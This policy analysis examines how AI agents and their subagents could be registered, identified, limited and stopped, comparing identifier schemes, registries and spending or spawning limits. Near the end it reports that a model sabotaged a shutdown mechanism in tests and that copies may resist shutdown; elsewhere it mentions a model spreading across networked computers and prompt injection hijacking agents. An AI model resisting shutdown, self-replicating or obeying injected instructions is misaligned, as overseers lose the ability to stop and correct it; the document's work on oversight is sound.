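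Arbel and colleagues deliberately leave subagents out. In their scheme, whatever a subagent does with an A-corp's credentials is the act of the A-corp, which can't escape liability by claiming that the subagent exceeded its instructions. The subagent has no separate legal existence. This works very well for the supplier, who has one defendant and doesn't need to learn which of 20 negotiators placed the order.

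Registration is less useful to somebody trying to stop the negotiators. The managing agent would give each subagent a token, which is a digital credential that grants narrow permissions, such as spending up to $100. An investigator could follow the signature on an order back through the chain of tokens to the A-corp and its owner. This method would miss any subagent that had not yet acted, as would the stored chains in Tallam's design. The managing agent could cancel tokens one by one if it had kept a list of them, but that list would amount to an operator's inventory.

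The exception is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026). It registers every agent that takes consequential actions and ties it to an identified person or organisation. An agent that copies itself must register each copy as a "child entry" beneath its own before the copy first acts, and subagents get child entries too. The software that checks an agent's actions would block requests from any copy without a child entry. A subagent's entry also outlasts the subagent, so a supplier could trace an order to the furniture company months after the negotiating subagent had ended.

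AULA's designers acknowledge that it mostly affects registered agents and can't prevent anyone from copying an openly available model onto their own hardware. They cite a test by Anthropic in which such a model spread to all eight computers on a network in four of five trials, although the testers had made the computers trivially easy to break into. The chain of credentials from parent to subagent exists only if the software that starts the subagents supports it. The designers have yet to write a formal specification or an analysis of possible attacks, and their simulation of how harm falls as more agents register has not yet produced results. For now, *Law at the Speed of AI* shows that a public register could include subagents, but not that they would be registered.

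A register that lists negotiators would also have to be fast. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to work for agents that exist for only 20 milliseconds. The check that Arbel and colleagues describe would take 5 to 15 times as long as that, and creating an entry is unlikely to be quicker than reading one. Volume is less of a problem. If 1,000 orders like the one for chairs were in progress and each started and finished 10 negotiators a minute, the register would have to record 20,000 changes a minute. Let's Encrypt handles 4 billion requests a day, or about 2.8 million a minute, although answering a request is easier than changing a legal record. An operator could avoid the wait by reserving a batch of entries in advance, but the register would then list negotiators that had not started, including some that never would.

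## The case for identifiers that others can check

A supplier with an unpaid order for 400 chairs only needs to know who sent the agent it dealt with, which doesn't require a national list of agents. The agent could carry that information itself, much as a car carries a number plate, which tells a passer-by almost nothing but lets the police find the owner after an accident.

Supporters of this approach think agents should show an identifier in their dealings, and a third party should hold the details behind it and release them only when somebody has good reason to ask. Most of the groundwork comes from three papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposed attaching identifiers to an agent's more important outputs, such as a purchase, along with an "agent card" describing the system, the particular instance and the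 people behind it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a design. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) added "identity binding", which means confirming who a person or company is and linking them to an agent or its actions.

Agents already carry some credentials, such as the token a website issues when an agent logs in. But Chan and colleagues point out that each token works for only one service. It can't show that the agent ordering from one supplier is the same agent that spammed another, or that two subagents have the same parent. IP addresses are also unreliable because they change and several users can share one.

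### What an ID contains

*IDs for AI Systems* defines an ID as a container for an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a string of characters unique to one instance. The suggested format has one part for the system and one for the instance, so all 20 negotiators in the furniture example would share the first part and differ in the second. An attribute is any information about the instance that might help somebody decide how to deal with it, such as past incidents, safety test results, its instructions or its links to other agents.

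The supplier also has to know that the ID really belongs to the agent it is dealing with. Chan and colleagues call an ID system verifiable if it defends against three attacks:

- **Tampering:** somebody alters the ID on its way to the supplier, for example to name a richer principal.
- **ID spoofing:** an attacker writes a false ID and claims that the software firm issued it.
- **Instance spoofing:** an attacker attaches the firm's genuine ID to a different agent.

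An encrypted connection protects against tampering, and a digital signature from the issuer protects against ID spoofing. The issuer can guard against instance spoofing by cryptographically binding the ID to a particular message, so that a copied ID won't match anyone else's messages.

These checks don't establish that the attributes are true. The paper leaves aside whether attributes are accurate and whether to trust the issuer, although a supplier would care about both. It gives the example of OpenAI, which had released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, hadn't updated the document describing the system's safety. An ID linking to that document would have passed every check even though the document was out of date.

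### Links to parents and descendants

The most important attributes for stopping agents are which AI systems an instance has created or is running, and which instances created it. The agent card in the first paper could record whether a user or another agent created the instance. *IDs for AI Systems* goes further and suggests linking each ID to the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants.

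The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical phone scam. A user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates subagents to do it, possibly through several AI companies. Each subagent gives its ID to a telephone service, which stores it with the record of the call. After victims complain, the police take the IDs from those records and go to the companies running the subagents, with a warrant if they need one. They then follow the parent links to the original agent and its user.

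Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the IDs may only have saved time here, since the police might have found the scammer anyway by asking internet providers to trace IP addresses. A scammer could also choose AI companies that don't issue IDs, or run the agents at home. To address this, they propose that the telephone service refuse agents without IDs, a small version of the duty on counterparties that Hadfield proposes.

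The police in this example follow the links upwards, from subagent to parent, which is easy because an agent's parent never changes and the issuer has to record it only once. A stop order has to go downwards, which is harder because a list of descendants is out of date as soon as the agent starts another subagent. If the northern regional agent showed its ID to a courier and then started five negotiators, the courier's copy would list none of them. The ID could instead link to a live record of descendants, but keeping that record current would require the software firm to run an inventory.

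Operators can link two instances only when they can see that one came from the other. If a user's own software combines the answers of two hosted agents into a third system, neither host can see that the third system exists. A user can also break the link by copying the text of an old session into a new one by hand. An operator could look for this by comparing what each user types into different sessions, but Chan and colleagues think such an intrusive check may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

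### Pseudonymous identifiers and escrow

The most complete version of the idea came from a two-day workshop in August 2026, where 25 people from AI labs, universities, industry, regulators and standards bodies discussed infrastructure for agents. According to Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), participants designed a system around pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, or PPIDs. To get a PPID, an agent must register with a third party and link itself to a principal. The supplier sees the PPID but not the principal's name.

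In existing login systems, "pairwise" means a user has a different identifier for each website, so the websites can't match up their records. If PPIDs work the same way, each of the 20 suppliers would see a different identifier. This would keep two suppliers from discovering that they were quoting to the same buyer and agreeing on a price.

The registry would also hold a profile of the agent. Hadfield and colleagues want some of its contents to be standard:

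- a "bill of materials" that lists the models the agent uses, the tests they or the agent have been through and the company that provides the agent
- the principal
- what the agent may do, and who approved it
- other details that depend on the setting, such as "intent", a high-level description of what the agent is trying to achieve

The intent field comes closer to recording the delegated task than anything in the standard AWS or Microsoft records. A supplier could ignore the profile, check only that the PPID exists, or ask for particular fields, depending on how much money is at stake.

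Suppose one supplier delivers the 400 chairs and nobody pays the £48,000. When the negotiator placed the order, the supplier's software confirmed that the negotiator's PPID existed and saved it. The supplier now sends the registry the PPID and its evidence of the debt. The link between the PPID and the principal may be in escrow, which means that a neutral third party holds it and discloses it only through due process of law. If so, the supplier goes to court to get the name. If the court agrees, the escrow holder looks up the PPID and gives the supplier the furniture company's name. It could also release the record of what the agent was allowed to do, which would show whether the company had authorised an order of that size. It could withhold the rest of the profile.

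The supplier can find out whom to sue without the software firm's help, even if the negotiator stopped running months ago. This is an advantage over an operator's inventory, which the supplier can't read. But a court application is worthwhile when £48,000 is at stake, not for a single £120 chair. Because checking is optional, a supplier that never saved the PPID has nothing to send. The trace also depends on the accuracy of the original registration, and Hadfield and colleagues don't explain how the registry would confirm that the furniture company had agreed to be the principal.

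The article leaves a similar gap on lineage. It states that an ID protocol should track agents' genealogy as they fork into separate versions, clone themselves or merge with other agents. But it offers no mechanism, and the profile's standard fields don't include parents or descendants. *IDs for AI Systems* has rules that would fill part of the gap. When a user branches a session by regenerating an answer, each branch gets a new ID that links back to the original. When software combines several instances into one, the combination gets a new ID that can link to all of them, since the originals may keep running. A reloaded session keeps its old ID. This last rule works badly for clones, because a user who reloaded the same saved session twice would have two agents with one ID.

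### Who vouches for the record

Other designs spread the records across many hosts. In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) propose NANDA, a system whose central index holds at most 120 bytes per agent, enough for an ID, a signature and the addresses of further information. A longer signed document, called AgentFacts, describes what the agent can do, how to reach it and who has certified it. Operators can update this document without changing the index. The designers want credentials to last less than five minutes, so that a certifier can withdraw one almost at once.

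The company running the index signs the index entry, and whoever issues the credentials signs the AgentFacts, so an independent auditor could vouch for an agent's skills. That is better than taking the operator's word for them. But the paper is inconsistent about whether the certifier has to be independent. It requires a signature from an issuer authorised under a trust framework, yet its outline of the format also allows self-certification. In the full example, Salesforce is the issuer of a certificate marked "verified" for its own translation agent. A supplier who checked the signature would learn only that Salesforce had vouched for its own description of the agent.

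Outside certifiers can be worse than useless if nobody checks their work. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman (2009), which they cite, found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate, and an agent with something to hide would have the same reason to buy one.

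Agent cards in the A2A protocol started out as plain self-descriptions. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a service publishes its card at a standard address on its own site and can choose whether to name the provider and whether to sign the card.

A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation explains that software checking a signed card fetches the signer's public key from a location given in the signature. An impostor could therefore sign a false card, point to its own key and pass the check. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article on a software vendor's site, notes that whoever checks the card still has to decide which signers to accept.

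| Record | Who vouches for it | Principal | Parent and descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID in *IDs for AI Systems* | The operator that issues it | Optional | Suggested links |
| Agent profile from Hadfield and colleagues | Whoever registers the agent | Standard field, possibly in escrow | Tracking required, but no standard field |
| AgentFacts from Raskar and colleagues | An outside certifier or the provider itself | No field | No field |
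| A2A agent card | The service that publishes it | No field | No field |

Google Cloud's list of agent card fields includes signatures and an icon, but not a parent. AgentFacts and agent cards can both name a provider, but in the furniture example that would be the software firm, so the supplier still wouldn't know who wanted the chairs. These formats were designed for finding and connecting to agents, and they have the same gaps as the directories and catalogues that operators use.

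### Privacy and concentration

If an agent does somebody's shopping, banking and correspondence, a record of the agent is nearly a record of the person. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to watch than people, because everything they do goes through the operator. A fixed identifier also works like a tracking cookie. Sellers who shared their data could learn what the person behind an agent likes to buy and then try to steer the agent. Chan and colleagues add that losing anonymity, or just fearing its loss, can deter whistleblowers, so identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

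Pairwise identifiers would make this kind of tracking harder, but they would also make it harder to spot an agent that misbehaves in several places. *IDs for AI Systems* describes another hypothetical case, in which a faulty shopping and media assistant starts spamming discussion forums and overloading other services. The operator receives complaints from each service about the same ID, investigates and may shut the agent down. If each service saw a different pairwise ID, only the registry could tell that the complaints concerned one agent.

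Each time a supplier checked a PPID, the registry could then record which agent that supplier was dealing with. By noon its logs might show that the furniture company had 20 suppliers quoting for chairs, which is what the pseudonyms were meant to hide. Putting the company's name in escrow elsewhere would help, but a thief who got into both databases, or a government that demanded both, could link the records. NANDA lets people fetch AgentFacts from a neutral host so that the agent's operator can't see who is asking, but this protects the supplier making the enquiry, not the furniture company.

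Identifiers could also concentrate the market for agents. If banks and shops accept IDs only from a few trusted operators, people who run their own agents may have to switch to those operators, whatever their terms or privacy practices. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic issuing service modelled on Let's Encrypt. They also recommend limited experiments in which services slow down agents without IDs but still let them in, mainly when those agents make large payments or contact people. Such experiments are a sensible start, though delays may not deter scammers.

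### Stolen identifiers

An attacker who stole the software firm's credentials could order chairs in the furniture company's name. The supplier would then trace the order to the wrong company, which would have to prove that somebody had broken the ID system. Chan and colleagues worry about such false accusations and advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses hardware to try to prevent identity theft. Each agent's identity depends on a secret key that cannot be copied out of a physical security chip or USB device, so a thief would need the device to impersonate the agent. The identity is permanent, and a device that has backed one agent can never back another in the same part of the registry. This stops an operator from escaping a bad reputation by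 registering again.

The rule suits a delivery robot much better than 25 short-lived agents in a data centre, which would need 25 devices. The agents could use virtual chips or ordinary software keys instead, at a lower level of trust. But the draft recommends that registrars accept no more than 20 software-key registrations an hour from one internet address. A firm that started 10 negotiators a minute from one address would reach that limit in two minutes. The draft also makes the human operator's contact address optional and has no field for a parent. A supplier might therefore be able to identify the chip used to order the chairs, but not anyone to sue.

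Hardware can't protect against an attacker who takes over the agent itself. Instructions hidden in a web page can sometimes hijack an agent that reads the page, and the agent would still show its genuine ID while working for the attacker. Chan and colleagues note that leaked logs of IDs would help attackers choose which agents to target.

### Why an identifier doesn't give a list

An agent shows its identifier only when it deals with somebody. In the furniture example, each of the 20 negotiators deals with one supplier, while the purchasing agent and the four regional agents communicate only with the firm's other agents. If all 20 suppliers pooled their records, they would find 20 of the 25 agents but miss the five that can start new ones.

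The third-party registry would be better placed, since every agent with a PPID has to register. But an agent doesn't need a PPID if its counterparties never ask for one. Hadfield and colleagues also don't settle whether each subagent must have its own. The standard profile fields don't include whether the agent is still running or where to send a stop order. Chan and colleagues leave open whether there should be a registry of agent IDs.

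Identifiers could still help the software firm check its own inventory. The monitor in the earlier example couldn't find the five missing agents. If they were all negotiators, the suppliers would have their IDs, and the firm could find the gaps by comparing the suppliers' records with its own. If one was a regional agent, no supplier would have dealt with it, but its negotiators' IDs could list it as their parent. The suppliers would also learn from these parent links that they were all dealing with one buyer. To keep the benefit of pairwise identifiers, the registry would have to show the links only to the firm or an investigator.

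## The case against relying on registries

Inventories, public registers and identifiers depend on somebody making an entry or showing an ID, and the people with the most to hide will avoid both. Critics also commonly object that the law can hold people responsible without a list, that an incomplete list can falsely reassure people, and that the effort might do more good if it went toward limiting what agents can do.

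Few people seem to have argued in print against registering AI agents as such. The objections come mostly from critics of older registers, trade groups that dislike prescriptive rules, readers' comments, and supporters of registration who concede a point. These objections could show that registries are useless, meaning they help nobody even when run well, or that they are insufficient, meaning they help but other measures are still needed. Most of the evidence shows only that they are insufficient.

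### The agents that most need finding

A furniture company has a reason to list an agent it may need to stop, but a phone scammer doesn't. Hadfield and colleagues, who want agents to carry IDs, concede that a malicious actor could cover its tracks, and that an AI with no human principal might run itself on poorly monitored computers to avoid detection. Chan and colleagues note that a lack of oversight or redress may hold back useful agents without deterring a determined criminal. This suggests that honest businesses will want a registry much more than criminals will.

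A registry can list nearly all agents and still miss most of the harmful ones. Suppose 1,000 agents are running and 20 of them are scams. If operators register 95% of the 980 honest agents and 10% of the scams, the registry lists 931 + 2 = 933 agents. It covers 93% of all agents but omits 18 of the 20 scams.

The best reply, using the same numbers, is that 18 of the 67 unregistered agents are scams, or 27%, compared with 2% of agents in general. A bank that refused unregistered agents would turn away those 18 scams and 49 honest customers, who could solve their problem by registering. But if operators had registered only half of the honest agents, 508 agents would have no entry and just 3.5% of those would be scams, so the bank would learn very little from a missing entry.

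Registration only works where somebody checks it. Hadfield and colleagues would require ID for consequential actions such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials, much as people need ID to open an account but not to pay cash. An agent might avoid the bank by using cryptocurrency. They consider this particularly dangerous because cryptocurrency lacks an identity layer and nobody can reverse a payment. A commenter on their article adds that a hijacked agent or an unaudited subagent may never present its credentials.

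The selection argument is strong against a voluntary public register and weaker against one that banks and cloud providers must check. It has little force against an operator's inventory, because delay or carelessness can explain its gaps.

### Responsibility without a list

The law can also assign responsibility based on what somebody did. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, for example, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk AI system or substantially modifies it. Another commenter on the article by Hadfield and colleagues cites this rule as a way to assign accountability without registration.

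If a recruitment firm buys an agent that screens job applicants and sells it under its own brand, the firm has a provider's duties whether or not it appears on any register. If only registered firms were held responsible, a firm could avoid those duties by not registering.

CCIA (2026), a trade association for communications and technology firms, argued against prescriptive regulation in general in a filing to NIST, the US standards agency. It wants new laws only where there is a demonstrable gap, and argues that consumer protection law already provides a baseline for holding people accountable when agents are used unfairly or deceptively.

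Article 25 applies only to high-risk systems, which leaves out the agents buying chairs. It also assigns regulatory duties rather than debts, so a supplier with an unpaid bill would still rely on contract law. It does not replace registration either, because a firm that becomes a provider under Article 25 also takes on the provider's duty to use the EU database.

The main reply, which Hadfield also makes, is that a victim still has to find the responsible party. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030. Somebody accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which bring in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. Some of the agents stopped running months ago, and nobody claims the one that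 authorised the connection. Investigators cannot hold whoever authorised it responsible until they establish who that was.

But this reply shows only that investigators need a way to trace actions, and good logs might be enough. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, told NIST that securing agents requires a way to attribute their actions to responsible parties. According to Kotz, two coalitions concerned with cybersecurity and digital identity asked for durable logs that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. Both requests could be met without a central list.

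Logs help less when the victim, like the supplier of the chairs, doesn't know who holds the logs. Under responsibility by conduct, the law can therefore decide who is liable without a registry, but victims may still need one to find that person.

### What happened with public registers of algorithms

An incomplete list can do harm if people think it is complete. In the furniture example, a manager who saw the stop order go out to all 24 listed agents might go home while five unlisted agents kept buying chairs.

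Governments have some experience of this problem because many publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched two of the first in September 2020. Within a month, the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised them, arguing that the mere possibility of being watched would improve how cities used AI.

Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, replied that the registers gave the public little to monitor. Of the eight entries they counted, Helsinki's five were mostly about chatbots, and Amsterdam's three covered parking control, sorting complaints about public spaces, and estimating who was illegally letting a home to tourists. Registration was voluntary, and neither city listed a system used in welfare or law enforcement. In 2021, the Dutch government fell over a scandal in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, had wrongly accused thousands of families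 of benefit fraud.

Even the entries that Amsterdam did publish were incomplete. The parking entry left out scanning vehicles that companies operated in the city, and an entry on crowd monitoring left out police trials of facial recognition in the same places. While Cath and Jansen were preparing their article, Amsterdam removed two entries from the register's homepage, and they couldn't establish why. They called the result "ethics theater", by analogy with security measures that look impressive but protect nobody.

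Their deeper objection, which would apply even to a complete register, is that registering a system after a city has started using it skips the question of whether the city should use it at all. They argued that registers are insufficient, but they still hoped the registers would succeed and called databases "a part of the puzzle" of AI governance.

The Amsterdam register became part of the Dutch national register on 1 January 2025, according to NL Digital Government. An undated summary by Eurofound, an EU agency, describes the national register as incomplete, with public bodies encouraged but not yet required to use it. In its entries, the Dutch competition and consumer regulator deliberately describes some algorithms only in broad terms, because full disclosure could weaken its oversight.

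Researchers in the Netherlands later interviewed people whom the registers were supposed to benefit. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023) describes the work at an early stage, when it included five registers and 20 interviews with managers, oversight authorities and outside watchdogs. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, found that public bodies disclosed information selectively and that watchdogs and oversight authorities did not find the registers useful. Nieuwenhuizen concluded that the registers were not yet a meaningful tool for transparency, but were "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". Registering might still discipline the organisations that do it.

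The most detailed evidence comes from the United States, where federal agencies must publish inventories of their uses of AI. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares three annual releases. The inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025, but entries had no permanent identifiers, so the researchers had to match them by title and description, partly by hand. They were able to link 1,332 uses in the 2024 release to entries in the 2025 release.

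In 2024, agencies classified 272 of the linked uses as affecting people's rights or safety. A year later, 44 of these were no longer in the top category, so agencies no longer had to report on their impact assessments, monitoring or appeals. Agencies moved 28 of the 44 straight to the lowest category, which required no justification, and gave none for 18 of them. The Justice Department used the same sentence in all 32 of its entries for uses that did need a justification.

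The 2025 form also dropped the 2024 question about whether a system could act without direct human involvement. The answers would have helped readers pick out agents. The government moved common commercial tools into a separate file, where 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot without describing what any individual office used it for. Anyone who judged the inventory by its length would have greatly overestimated how fast oversight was improving.

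Canada's first federal register, published in November 2025, has a similar weakness. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems on it and found that entries focused more on technical descriptions than on the training, judgement and uncertainty involved in using the systems. They warned of "visibility without contestability", where people can see a system but cannot challenge it. Das, Vashistha and colleagues review research that found registers across 72 countries rarely include questions about appeals, risks or outside evaluation.

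These studies are good evidence that public registers leave out important things, often the most sensitive. They are much weaker evidence that registers give false assurance, because they mostly examine what the registers contain and don't measure whether anyone became less careful after reading one. The Dutch watchdogs don't seem to have been falsely reassured. A flawed register also gives critics evidence they can use. Das, Vashistha and colleagues could count the 44 reclassified uses because agencies had published both lists, and without those lists outsiders would have had trouble asking why the classifications changed.

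For agents, an operator could reduce the risk by showing an estimate of completeness beside the list. A manager who read "about 80% of running agents" would have a reason to stay at work and look for the rest. These public registers all list systems, and some are updated only once a year, so they can't show how well anyone would keep a list of agents that last a few minutes.

### Limiting what agents can start, spend and reach

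The remaining objection is that an operator could spend its time limiting the damage agents can do instead of trying to list them all.

In January 2026, NIST (2026) asked for advice on securing agents, including ways to constrain and monitor what they can access. It received more than 930 comments, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarised the main filings in *Securing AI Agent Systems* and found that filers most often recommended least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions its task needs), isolation and controls that operate while the agent is running. Several filers wanted at least one of these controls to be outside the AI model, and some cited attacks that had beaten models' own defences more than 90% of the time. The recommendations don't measure how much harm each control prevents, and some came from companies that sell such controls.

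A spending limit could have helped the furniture company a great deal. Forty chairs at £120 cost £4,800. If a payment service refused to go above that total, the agents could not pay for 400 chairs at that price, however many were running and whether or not anyone had listed them. The limit has to apply to the whole order, since 20 negotiators with £4,800 each could spend £96,000. Somebody also has to set it separately from the task. If the person who typed 400 instead of 40 also calculated the budget, the limit would be £48,000 and the mistaken order would go through.

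An operator could limit how many agents start, too. If each agent may start at most *b* subagents, and there may be at most *d* levels below the first agent, the largest possible number of agents is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

If each agent can start five subagents and there are two levels of subagents, the maximum is 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents. A third level raises it to 156. This formula counts every agent ever started. If agents may replace subagents that have finished, it limits only the number running at once, and the software has to track which ones have finished.

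Alternatively, the operator could give the purchasing agent 24 permits, each good for starting one subagent. The purchasing agent would use four to start the regional agents and pass five to each of them. As long as nothing can start without a permit, there can never be more than 25 agents, and the operator doesn't need a central list to enforce this limit. But a negotiator that could reach another company's model through an API might start an agent without a permit, so the operator would also have to restrict what its agents can reach.

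Isolation is the strongest argument that agents can be stopped without a list. The software firm could run all 25 agents inside one virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. Shutting down the machine would stop every agent in it, including the five with no registry entry. The firm would need a separate machine for each customer's order to avoid stopping other people's agents too. Shutting down a machine also wouldn't stop another company's delivery agent or cancel orders that suppliers had already accepted.

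An operator that has neither limits nor an inventory should probably start with limits, because a spending cap works even when the inventory is wrong. But limits have to allow everything the operator expected to want when it set them. If the furniture company finds 40 second-hand chairs and no longer needs new ones, its agents are still within their budget and permissions. Somebody has to stop them, and would still need an inventory to stop just one branch.

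Supporters of limits on agents' permissions often want identification as well. CCIA recommends minimum permissions, audit trails, and tokens that confirm an agent's identity. Wallsten and Oh Lam found a large group of filers who wanted every agent to have a unique, verifiable credential.

Spending limits also face the selection problem, because scammers won't cap their own agents. A bank or another outside party has to impose the limit. Hadfield and colleagues discuss restricting the transactions agents can make and freezing accounts linked to rogue agents, but warn that strict limits could push agents towards less regulated financial systems. To limit the total spending of one person's agents, the bank also has to know which agents belong to that person. Otherwise, a scammer with ten agents under ten names would get ten separate limits.

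## What should count as one agent

Anyone who keeps a registry has to decide what counts as one agent, as does a bank that gives each agent a spending limit. The furniture example counts each running copy as an agent, for a total of 25. The software firm could argue that it runs only three agents, for purchasing, regions and negotiating, or that 25 copies working on one order are a single agent. A duty to register "every agent" could therefore mean 25 entries, three or one, and the firm would have an obvious reason to prefer a single entry.

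Arbel and colleagues raise the same problem in their story about the home internet connection, where the assistant and its 17 copies could be one agent or 18. They give six reasons why agents are hard to count, and all six could arise in an order for chairs. Twenty near-identical negotiators might be one agent or many. A negotiator may ask another company's model to check a contract, so two models do what looks like one agent's work. The firm may copy only the negotiator's model, or its instructions and conversation too, and if both copies keep running, it's unclear which is the original. The northern regional agent may get a new model and new instructions halfway through the order but keep its notes, which makes it unclear whether it's still the same agent. Most negotiators run for only minutes. And the firm can't settle the matter by checking each agent's goals, because nobody can reliably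 read them from a model's inner workings, and two negotiators that both offer £115 may have different goals.

Chan and colleagues define an instance, or running copy, as corresponding to one context window (the text a model can take into account at once) and the user who started it. For a chatbot, this is roughly one chat session. The definition is workable but leaves out memory. If the regional agent saved its notes, ended, and started again from those notes in a new session, it would count as two instances, although its suppliers would notice no difference.

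### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which ties an agent's action to a human principal, from thick identity, which picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit that has coherent goals and that the law can reward or punish.

Thin identity doesn't require an exact count. The software firm only has to keep different customers' agents apart, so that each bill goes to the right company. Honest users may resist even this. Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who uses agents risks liability for what the agents do, and so has some reason to prefer that the agents' actions be hard to trace.

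They think thin identity will not be enough. The principal may be abroad, dead or broke. More importantly, even a careful principal may have had no practical way to prevent the harm, since the point of delegating is to avoid checking every decision. They compare this with a Walmart employee who commits a murder that no manager ordered or could have foreseen. The law punishes the employee, who could have prevented the murder by choosing not to commit it.

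The comparison is incomplete because the employee already has money and liberty to lose, whereas an agent has nothing to lose until the law lets it control property. Thick identity is therefore necessary only if lawmakers decide to punish agents directly. They could instead make principals pay for all the harm their agents do. Even a principal who can't supervise every decision would then have a reason to choose safer agents or use fewer of them.

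If the law does punish agents, it has to draw the boundaries between them in the right places. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything and hand Betty her savings before a court can take them. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Similarly, shutting down one negotiator would deter nothing if the other 19 were pursuing the same goal.

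### Whether owning property would create lasting units

Arbel and colleagues don't propose that regulators work out which agents share goals. They argue that agents would sort themselves into suitable units if they had to hold property through A-corps, the AI-run companies they propose. The argument runs as follows:

1. Agents pursue goals and change their behaviour when the costs change.
2. Whatever its goal, an agent needs resources, above all the computing power it runs on.
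3. Agents hold resources through an A-corp. Whoever has the A-corp's main key controls its assets, and the law offers no remedy if an agent with permission to spend them misuses them.
4. The keyholder therefore gives broad permissions only to agents that share its goals, and narrow permissions to the rest.
5. Keyholders sometimes misjudge this. Their A-corps waste money on conflicting projects and eventually close.
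6. The A-corps that survive each pursue a coherent set of goals, so a court can deter one by threatening its property.

Suppose an agent told to book a flight to Istanbul holds the key, and a copy told to book one to Copenhagen asks for access. The keyholder might let the copy look up the price of a car to the airport, then let it book the car, and extend its permissions as it proves reliable. Nobody outside the A-corp has to know how many agents it contains. Arbel and colleagues think the law can use agents' tendency to acquire resources to control them, whereas writers on AI risk usually treat that tendency as a danger.

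The claim that agents respond to penalties is the easiest to accept, because it requires only that they behave as if they had goals, not that they fear or enjoy anything. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models react to changing legal penalties, though they give no results from it in the article. But an agent can respond to a penalty only if it still exists when the penalty arrives. A lawsuit over the chairs might take a year, while the negotiators last a few minutes and the purchasing agent may end when the order does. The damages would then come out of the owner's investment. That may make the owner more careful, but thin identity already provides this kind of human accountability.

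The argument about resources is weaker, because the agents' money ultimately belongs to somebody else. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if an agent's goals differ from its owner's, the owner may take all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp. They reply that the owner of a profitable A-corp might instead let its agents spend some of the assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. A furniture company seems unlikely to agree to this. An owner could also refill the account after every fine, and then the fines would cost the agents nothing. And the 25 agents can run without an A-corp, because the software firm pays for their computing.

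If keyholders can't tell which agents share their goals, the argument depends on badly organised A-corps going out of business. Arbel and colleagues compare this to competition between ordinary companies, but plenty of companies survive for decades with departments working against each other, so the comparison should make readers less confident in the argument. An A-corp may also do a great deal of harm before it runs out of money.

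Even if every step worked, the argument would show only that each A-corp pursues one set of goals. Thick identity also requires the reverse, that agents with one set of goals don't spread themselves over several A-corps. Limited liability gives them a reason to do so. Suppose an A-corp with £100,000 considers a scheme that would earn £20,000 but carries a 30% chance of an £80,000 court judgment. The expected result is a loss of £4,000, so the threat of a lawsuit works. If the keyholder runs the scheme through a second A-corp with £10,000, a court can take at most £30,000, including the gain:

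£20,000 − 0.3 × £30,000 = £11,000

The scheme is now profitable. It repeats the problem of Anna and Betty, with companies in place of twins. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs and minimum funding to discourage such splitting, and note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with customers. They also want courts to be quick to hold owners personally liable when an A-corp has too little money. These measures would help, but a keyholder needs only one spare A-corp to profit from this scheme.

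The available evidence doesn't point to a stable unit that today's models behave as if they were preserving. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down, although other models showed no such effect. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. If a sentence in the prompt can change what a model appears to preserve, a registrar can't easily use that behavior to decide where one entry ends and the next begins.

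The boundary of an agent matters in practice. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its retired models, partly because a model might otherwise act unsafely to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise can reassure an agent only if what Anthropic preserves shares the agent's goals. The A-corp avoids this problem because its survival is defined legally, and anyone can check whether a company still exists. But Arbel and colleagues concede that instances inside an A-corp might still resist their own shutdown.

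The emergence argument is therefore a prediction about a legal form that nobody has tried, and a registry shouldn't rely on it yet. Nor does it need to, because the furniture company can stop its agents without knowing whether they share goals, as long as it knows where they are.

### What each unit lets an overseer do

A registry could list deployed systems, running instances, delegated tasks or legal entities. With the chairs, each choice gives a different list:

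| Unit | Entries for the chairs | What an overseer can stop | What an overseer can trace | What the total measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed system | 3 | Every copy of one kind, including those working for other customers | A fault to a product and its version | Products in use |
| Running instance | 25 | One copy, or a branch if entries name parents | An action to the copy that took it | Copies running |
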